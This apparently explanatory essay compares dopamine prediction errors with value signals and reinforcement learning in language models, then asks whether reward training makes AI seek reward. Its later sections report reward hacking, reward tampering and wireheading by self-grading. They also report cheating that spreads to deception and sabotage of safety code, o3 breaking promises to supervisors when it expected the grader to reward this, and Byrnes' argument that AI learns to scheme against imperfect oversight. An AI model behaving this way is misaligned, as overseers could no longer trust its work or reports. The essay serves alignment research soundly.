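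They then looked for the errors inside the model with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The activity of one feature in layer 34 correlated with the TD errors of the fitted Q-learning model (r = 0.58), and it jumped when the experimenters changed the rewards or the results of a move without warning. Setting this feature to zero made the model play worse and less like a Q-learner. As a control, they zeroed the feature least related to TD errors, and this did not make the model play less like a Q-learner.

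In another task, the model read the moves of a Q-learning program in a five-by-five grid and had to predict the next one. It predicted better when the prompt showed the true rewards than when it showed random ones, so it was using the rewards. Switching off four features that correlated strongly with the program's TD errors (r ≥ 0.75) clearly hurt its predictions, while switching off unrelated features had little effect.

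The model also read random walks around a network of named points, with no rewards. Features again correlated with TD errors, this time in predicting which points would come up. Such predictions make up the successor representation, which Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed to explain dopamine responses to neutral events. Pretraining thus seems to have produced something like a general method for learning sequences, with reward as one of many things to predict.

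These experiments come closer to showing a teaching signal than the study of dopamine neurons does, because the feature affects how well the model learns the game. But a transformer doesn't need to correct a stored value after each round, since it can reread every earlier reward before each choice. The experimenters also switched off the layer 34 feature just before each choice, so this may have impaired the choice rather than the learning.

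### Learning without changing connections

Neuroscientists had already suggested that brains learn in a similar way. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine slowly trains the prefrontal cortex by changing its connections, until it can learn quickly through its activity alone. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that in this process, called meta-reinforcement learning, an outer loop of slow weight changes produces an inner loop that is itself a learning algorithm.

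The idea came from artificial networks whose activity feeds back into itself. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), training such networks by reinforcement on a series of related choice tasks enables them to adapt to new tasks of the same kind without further changes to their weights.

Suppose that in every task, one of two buttons gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A simple learner with a learning rate of 0.1 starts by valuing the left button at 0.5 and raises this to 0.55 after one reward from pressing it. A network trained on hundreds of these tasks can do much better. By Bayes' rule, that single reward makes it 90% likely that left is the good button, and the network's activity can carry this conclusion to the next trial.

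*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists findings that the theory explains. For example, animals learn faster after meeting many tasks with the same structure, and learners adjust their learning rate to how changeable the environment is. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Hattori and colleagues on the orbitofrontal cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex. When the better option kept switching, improvement from one session to the next depended on changes in connections there, while learning within a session depended on ongoing activity.

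Llama has the same two levels of learning, with pretraining as the outer loop and learning from the prompt during the game as the inner one. The outer loops differ because Llama's weights came from predicting text, while the prefrontal network in Wang's theory learns from reward. In that theory, dopamine is part of the outer loop, and the prefrontal network it has trained quickly tracks values. So if the TD-like features in Llama have a counterpart in the brain, it is more likely to be prefrontal activity than dopamine. Muller and colleagues found that prefrontal neurons in monkeys can carry prediction errors too.

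### A signal about progress is not yet a teaching signal

A probe trained to predict an error can use any signal that correlates with it, whether that is an internal estimate of success or a phrase such as "wait, that's wrong". Recordings of dopamine neurons have the same problem, so the case that dopamine drives learning rests heavily on experiments that use optogenetics to add or remove dopamine and then look for a lasting change in behaviour.

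Developers write the rule that trains a language model, so we know where the teaching signal is. That signal is the advantage, which GRPO calculates without using the activity of the model's dopamine neurons. Switching coordinate 1,517 on or off would change the gradient that the advantage multiplies, as changing any other coordinate could, but the advantage would stay the same for the same answers and rewards. PPO could be a partial exception if its critic shared hidden states with the policy, because value neurons might then contribute to the critic's prediction.

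*Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (Hennig, Burrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that brief dopamine activity contributes to learning and also drives an animal's learned response to a cue. This is in tension with a finding by Coddington and colleagues, whose mice didn't immediately change their licking when they got extra dopamine at a tone. If Hennig and colleagues are right, a signal that affected a model's next step without changing its weights would share one of dopamine's roles, but not the role in learning that prompted the comparison with TD learning.

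### Is one neuron a meaningful unit?

Whether a language model has a "value neuron" can depend on the choice of axes for its hidden state, the shared vector that each layer reads from and adds to. In theory, those axes are arbitrary. Suppose a model stores a value v as 0.6v in one coordinate and 0.8v in another. Someone could rotate the axes so that a single coordinate held all of v, then adjust the weights to match. The result would be a model with a value neuron that gives essentially the same answers as the original, which had none.

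In practice, the coordinate axes do seem to matter somewhat. Caples and Neuhaus note that, in theory, no coordinate in a transformer should be more important than any other, yet the coordinates vary widely in size. Anthropic researchers had suspected that this was caused by the Adam optimiser, a common training algorithm that rescales updates separately for each coordinate. Value could therefore concentrate in a few coordinates, but this may be a by-product of the optimiser.

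Most of the recent debate about neurons concerns different units, those inside each layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Each unit passes through its own nonlinear function, so rotating the units freely would change what the model computes. Many researchers still considered these neurons too tangled to interpret and used tools such as sparse autoencoders instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this view by showing that researchers can describe a model's computations about as sparsely with MLP neurons as with autoencoder features.

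In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate sides and estimated that about 90% of these sides in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Cammarata warns that the figure depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what counts as one job. In November, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found similar evidence by looking at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron fires for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" both times. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

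But a neuron can have a clear function and still be one of many that a model needs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, zeroed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised "expert" parts of one model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on loss to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

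This work makes it more plausible that some MLP neuron's function is to track success. It doesn't confirm the value neurons of Xu and colleagues, because those are coordinates of the hidden state rather than MLP neurons. To confirm them, researchers would have to identify which MLP neurons write to those coordinates and which read from them, and check what those neurons do in ordinary text as well as in mathematics.

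### Experiments that would justify the name

Kim and colleagues separated value from error in mice by suddenly moving them forward in a virtual corridor. Experimenters could do the same with text by taking a half-finished solution, inserting the key step, and following it with several routine paragraphs, so that the chance of success runs 0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8. A value signal should rise and stay high, while an error signal should rise by 0.6 and then return to zero. They would need to use other problems to choose the coordinates beforehand, and to vary the wording so that a phrase typical of success couldn't produce the result.

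To show that a model learns from the TD signal within a prompt, researchers would need an experiment like the optogenetic ones. Suppose a model's estimate for a choice is 0.4, the reward is 1, and the model behaves as if its learning rate were 0.5. Its estimate should rise to 0.7. If the researchers hold the TD feature at zero only while the model processes the reward, the estimate should stay at 0.4. If they force the feature to −0.4, the estimate should fall to 0.2, even though the prompt still shows a reward of 1. They would then leave the feature alone and observe the model's later choices. Changes of the predicted size and direction would be strong evidence that the model learns from the error. If the choices didn't change, the model might be using the reward in the prompt without relying on the TD feature.

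To be fully comparable to dopamine, a signal produced inside the model would have to control changes in the model's weights. Developers could build such a system. Xu and colleagues suggest that their probes might guide further training, and a program could do this by using the dopamine probe's score as the reward for each paragraph. Experimenters could then change the signal while keeping the answer and the outside reward the same, and check whether the weights and the model's later answers changed in the direction expected from the new signal.

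## Does a system trained on reward come to want reward?

Reward can change what a learner does without becoming something the learner pursues. An AI trained on reward will therefore not necessarily come to crave it, though people often infer that it will because dopamine plays a part in both learning and craving. But research from 2026 shows that some language models do act on what they believe a grader rewards, and that this tendency can grow during reinforcement learning. The tendency depends on the models' beliefs about graders, whereas a mouse can learn from dopamine without having any beliefs about it.

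### Where the reward comes from

An animal's brain computes its own reward. Water is rewarding to a thirsty mouse because circuits in its brain monitor the body's need for it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, argues in *We need a field of Reward Function Design* that this computation mainly involves the hypothalamus and brainstem. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression or parenting, and argues that even human desires for friendship and justice ultimately come from such cells. Byrnes also holds that the cortex learns from scratch, which many evolutionary psychologists would dispute. On either view, the brain produces the reward signal itself, and the values it learns guide the animal's choices as it makes them.

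A language model's reward comes from outside the network, from a reward model or a checking program. The score is not normally part of the model's input, so the network can't detect it as a rat detects food. When people use the model, there is usually no score, and no prediction of one because developers discard the critic that made those predictions. The model can still have information about scoring. Its pretraining data describe how developers train AI, and a model that is writing a program may run the tests and read the results.

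The word "reward" also has two meanings, a training signal and a goal. A hungry rat wants the food pellet, and the dopamine burst helps it learn how to get one. If language models were like the rat in this respect, they would come to want whatever raises the score, such as passing tests, and not the score itself. The philosopher de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on the concept of reward. It should be simple enough to be an innate training signal, but it should also be something of basic value that the agent tries to achieve. People who infer AI motives from dopamine treat evidence for a training signal as evidence for a goal.

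### Reward as a shaper

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes the best-known argument against inferring that a system trained on reward comes to want reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without the reward. The argument concerns methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, so it applies to the usual ways of training language models on reward.

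Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 each time it puts rubbish in a bin, and the bin is always in a blue room. The robot might be pursuing a tidy floor, a blue room with a full bin, or the reward. During training, all three goals lead to the same actions and the same rewards, so the reward can't favour one over another. The goal that develops depends on the computations already producing the robot's actions. Turner expects those computations to be mostly about rubbish and bins.

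Suppose the robot learns that pressing a button triggers the reward. It has never received reward for acting on thoughts about reward, so this knowledge alone gives it no motive to press. If it cares about tidying, it has a reason not to, because the reward would train it to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish. Turner thinks this is also why most people don't want to wirehead, or stimulate their own reward signal directly.

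Some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest total reward, but Turner argues that the conditions for these proofs don't hold in the real world, where no learner can try everything. If they did hold for people, and cocaine on another continent were rewarding enough, everyone would eventually travel there to take it. Selecting for something also doesn't guarantee that the result will want it. Evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but animals mostly want other things, such as food and sex.

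This shows that reward training need not produce a desire for reward, though it may still often do so. Turner accepts that some people value reward for its own sake, and thinks most people would rather feel the pleasure of pizza without eating any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. The monkeys that came to prefer a cue paired with dopamine stimulation also show that an animal can learn to choose the dopamine signal after experiencing it.

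Language models also differ from the robot because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it can reinforce. Turner had not analysed this difference in 2022, but has since accepted the point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than before.

*Demand characteristics* develops the same objection with a comparison from psychology, where participants who guess the purpose of an experiment may change their behaviour to suit it. If a language model scores higher by working out what its grader rewards, training strengthens that habit. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests why the habit could become dominant. Asking what will score well helps with every task, so training may reinforce it more often than a skill like debugging, which helps only with programming.

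A third objection is that a simple training method can produce a more sophisticated learner. *When is reward ever the optimization target?* notes that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The networks in Wang's theory of the prefrontal cortex are one possible example. Reinforcement trains them to search each new task for the button that gives reward, which can reasonably be described as seeking reward. But those networks receive their past rewards as inputs, while a language model usually doesn't receive its score.

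### Why Byrnes worries more about brain-like AI

Byrnes agrees with Turner that a brain-like AI probably wouldn't care about its reward signal above everything else, but he worries about what it would want instead. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), he argues that an AI that chooses its actions by reinforcement learning or by planning ahead will tend to be ruthless, because nothing in those algorithms makes it care about people. An AI that pursued a mixture of other goals, rather than the reward exactly as written, would be just as dangerous if those goals didn't include concern for people.

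Byrnes makes the argument more precise in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025). A "behaviorist" reward depends only on the AI's visible actions and the state of the world, so it can't distinguish an AI that dislikes lying from one that dislikes getting caught. Suppose breaking a rule gives a reward of +1 if the overseer misses it and −1 if the overseer notices, which happens 80% of the time, while obeying gives 0. An AI that can't predict when the overseer will notice learns to obey, because breaking the rule every time gives an average of −0.6. An AI that can predict this gets an average of 0.2 by breaking the rule only when the overseer will miss it. Byrnes argues that traps don't solve the problem, just as punishing failed escapes doesn't make a prisoner want to stay in prison.

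One commenter on the essay objects that Byrnes assumes a perfectly capable scheming AI but flawed AI overseers. The commenter proposes starting with a human overseer and using each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. In the example, if overseers notice 99% of violations, the gain from selective rule-breaking falls to 0.01, and the AI has few successes to learn from. Byrnes answers that some incentive to scheme will remain as long as oversight is imperfect. That is true, but it doesn't show that such a small incentive would shape the AI's motives.

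People are a harder case for Byrnes because he thinks human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He thinks this is because the brain's reward function is not behaviorist, meaning that its social drives respond partly to a person's own thoughts, so someone can feel bad about a lie nobody discovers. This is plausible, but he acknowledges that the 2025 essay doesn't explain in detail why his argument fails for such rewards. If he is right, the brain's reward function is the part AI developers would most need to copy, and we can learn little about how it works from research on dopamine errors.

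Byrnes thinks today's language models are different because most of their abilities come from imitating human text. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he illustrates this with rough, partly invented numbers. The probability of writing a correct proof might be 10⁻⁵⁰ for a model with random weights, 0.1% for a pretrained model, and 30% for a model that has also had reinforcement learning. Pretraining would then account for about 156 of the 164 doublings in that probability. People who behave kindly in the text a model imitates are usually not hiding a plot, so the model's kindness is probably not hiding one either.

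He still held this view in July 2026, when he published *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*. One of his arguments is that imitation provides information with every token, while reinforcement learning needs far more tokens to provide the same amount. A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit, even if the answer runs to 20,000 tokens. But counting doublings or bits doesn't measure how much training changes a model's motives. In the proof example, the last eight doublings raise the success rate from almost zero to nearly a third, and a similar rise in how often a model cheats would matter a great deal.

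Byrnes expects that more reinforcement learning will weaken the good influence of human text, particularly when a program checks the answers. So his claim is about the balance between imitation and reward, which developers can change.

### Drugs and errors that never go away

Addiction is the most familiar example of a brain that has learned to want the wrong thing. Dudhabhate and Costa mention the idea that drugs cause unbounded prediction errors. It comes from a 2004 model by the neuroscientist David Redish. Many addictive drugs raise dopamine directly, so Redish proposed that they add an amount D to the TD error that no prediction can cancel:

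δ = max(r + γV(next) − V(current) + D, D)

The second term in the brackets keeps the error at or above D, however much reward the brain expects. The table below compares food, which has a reward of 1, with a drug that has the same reward and a D of 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5, there is no discounting, and no further reward follows.

| Trial | Error for food | Value of the food cue afterwards | Error for the drug | Value of the drug cue afterwards |
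|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0.5 | 1.625 |
| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 25.6 |

The value of the drug cue grows without limit, which would explain why some people pursue a drug at the expense of everything else. This happens only because the error has a minimum. If the drug simply gave a larger reward of 1.5, the value would settle at 1.5 and the error would disappear.

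The model predicts that blocking should not occur with drugs. Because a drug always causes a prediction error, an animal should learn about a new cue even if another cue already predicts the drug. In 2007, Leigh Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats with cocaine and found blocking. A 2014 study of nicotine by Adi Jaffe and colleagues had mixed results, with no blocking in the animals that responded most strongly to the drug.

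The cocaine result counts against the claim that learning can never cancel the prediction errors drugs cause. Steinberg and colleagues did overcome blocking by stimulating dopamine neurons, but they timed a strong burst to coincide with the sugar water, whereas cocaine slows the removal of dopamine after neurons release it. Even a direct burst may be partly predictable, because mice studied by Campbell and colleagues developed a weaker dopamine response to stimulation they had learned to expect. Redish's mechanism could still operate for some drugs or in some individuals, but the evidence does not support it as a general account of addiction.

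### Cheating on the test

Reward hacking is the AI behaviour most often compared to addiction. A language model rewarded for passing tests might write code that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers instead of solving the problem. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) describes four games with different loopholes, including ones that let models tamper with the reward or grade their own work. Models trained in these games often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

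How a model cheats may depend on what grades it. In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (2026), Byrnes suggests that human approval encourages flattery, automatic checks encourage models to meet the literal terms of the test by any means, and approval from another language model encourages tricks that fool that model. He blames automatic checks for the incidents in which models broke into outside systems during tests. His account fits many examples, but he relied on other people's reports and ran no experiment linking those incidents to a particular reward.

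In both reward hacking and addiction, the learner has found a way to get a signal without the thing it usually accompanies. The dopamine response normally follows things an animal needs, and a high test score normally follows working code.

A drug changes the learning signal itself, whereas a model that cheats by printing the expected answers leaves the scoring program and the learning rule unchanged. GRPO's baseline can also adjust fully to the cheating. Once every answer in a group succeeds by cheating, every advantage is zero. The model keeps cheating, but training no longer pushes it to cheat more. In Redish's model of addiction, by contrast, the value of the drug cue keeps growing.

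A model that controlled its own reward would be a closer parallel. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) gives conditions under which controlling the reward is always a better strategy than doing the task. For example, if a model's own grade is its reward, giving itself full marks gets at least as much reward as solving the problem, with less effort. Even this differs from Redish's model, because if the language model gave every answer in a group full marks, GRPO would subtract the group's average and cancel the reward. To match the drug, a developer would have to add a bonus after that subtraction, and only for the cheating answers.

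Hacking can also affect behaviour well beyond the original task. In an experiment reported in November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about possible cheats, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more likely to deceive people, cooperate with malicious requests and sabotage code for AI safety research, although none of this earned reward in training. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

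This last result is good evidence for Turner's view that reward shapes behaviour without determining the motive. The model was rewarded for the same kind of cheating in both cases, but learned different things depending on what it had read about the cheating. A scalar prediction error doesn't contain that difference. But the experimenters had taught the model about cheats, so the study is weaker evidence of how often such behaviour arises by itself.

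### Do models look for the reward itself?

A model can cheat without thinking about reward, for instance by always skipping difficult tests because this worked in training. If it does think about reward, it may still work honestly because it expects the grader to reward honest work. Turner's *2025-era “reward hacking” does not show that reward is the optimization target* adds that even a model that writes about getting a higher reward may have different motives, or may be using "reward" as shorthand for doing well. In an Anthropic experiment that Turner cites, researchers led a model towards tampering, but it altered its own reward function in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

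Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader changes its behaviour. They trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbook pages. For one copy, these documents said that the grader rewards a certain coding style and that the developer prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. The measure of reward-seeking is:

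grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the developer, and near zero for one that ignores both. The developer's opposing preference matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt the style because it assumed that users wanted it too.

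Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training. Gaps between other authorities, such as users and the developer, stayed fairly flat, so the model had not just become more obedient in general.

They also used a task that a model could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* gives the results for two versions of o3:

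| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it believed honesty would be rewarded, so an ordinary honesty test could make a reward-seeking model look safer than it is. In another check, a model that Redwood Research had trained to cheat had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

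*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the user asks for one kind of number, but a hint in the prompt suggests that another kind will earn the reward. The model followed the hint more often as reinforcement learning went on. This increase occurred when the hint mentioned a "score" or "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or "loss", so the hint didn't work just by being noticeable. The final version sometimes followed the hint even after a warning that this would be misaligned and that people would review its reasoning, though the released o3 did so less often.

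These results count against the view that reinforcement learning can't make a language model seek reward, but they do not show that the model values reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking even if it pleases the grader only to protect some other goal, and *A Toy Environment* concludes that researchers can't yet tell whether o3 seeks reward for its own sake or to serve another goal. Most of the evidence also comes from versions of one model that had not yet had safety training.

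Højmark and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by giving them documents to learn from, without rewarding either coding style. A language model can therefore pursue reward as an idea it has read about, which the similarity between TD errors and dopamine would not have led anyone to predict. By contrast, a mouse can learn from its dopamine neurons without knowing it has them, and nobody can change its behaviour by telling it what the experimenter plans to reward.

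### Does a training reward feel good?

In everyday English a reward is pleasant, so the word can suggest that a model enjoys a high score. Turner proposes replacing it with "cognition-updater", which describes what the number does in training without implying pleasure.

The dopamine evidence doesn't support the idea that the score is pleasant. Even in animals, dopamine is more closely linked to wanting than to liking. Turner also doubts that pleasure and reward prediction error are the same thing in the brain, but doesn't claim to know how they are related. If a prediction error isn't the same as pleasure in a rat, similar arithmetic in a training program is no reason to think a language model feels pleasure.

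The arithmetic of GRPO makes the idea even less plausible. Suppose one developer scores correct answers 1 and wrong answers 0, while another scores them 0 and −1. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each score, which removes the difference, so two identical models that wrote the same answers would get exactly the same updates. If positive scores were pleasant and negative ones painful, the first model would have enjoyed its training and the second would have suffered, even though both performed the same calculations.

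The advantage is the same for both models, but it is also calculated outside the network, and it is zero for a group in which every answer is correct. If pleasure corresponded to the advantage, a model would stop enjoying its success on a problem once it could solve it every time. None of this proves that language models have no feelings. Evidence that they do would have to come from what happens inside the network while it runs, and neither the score nor the advantage is normally an input to that process.
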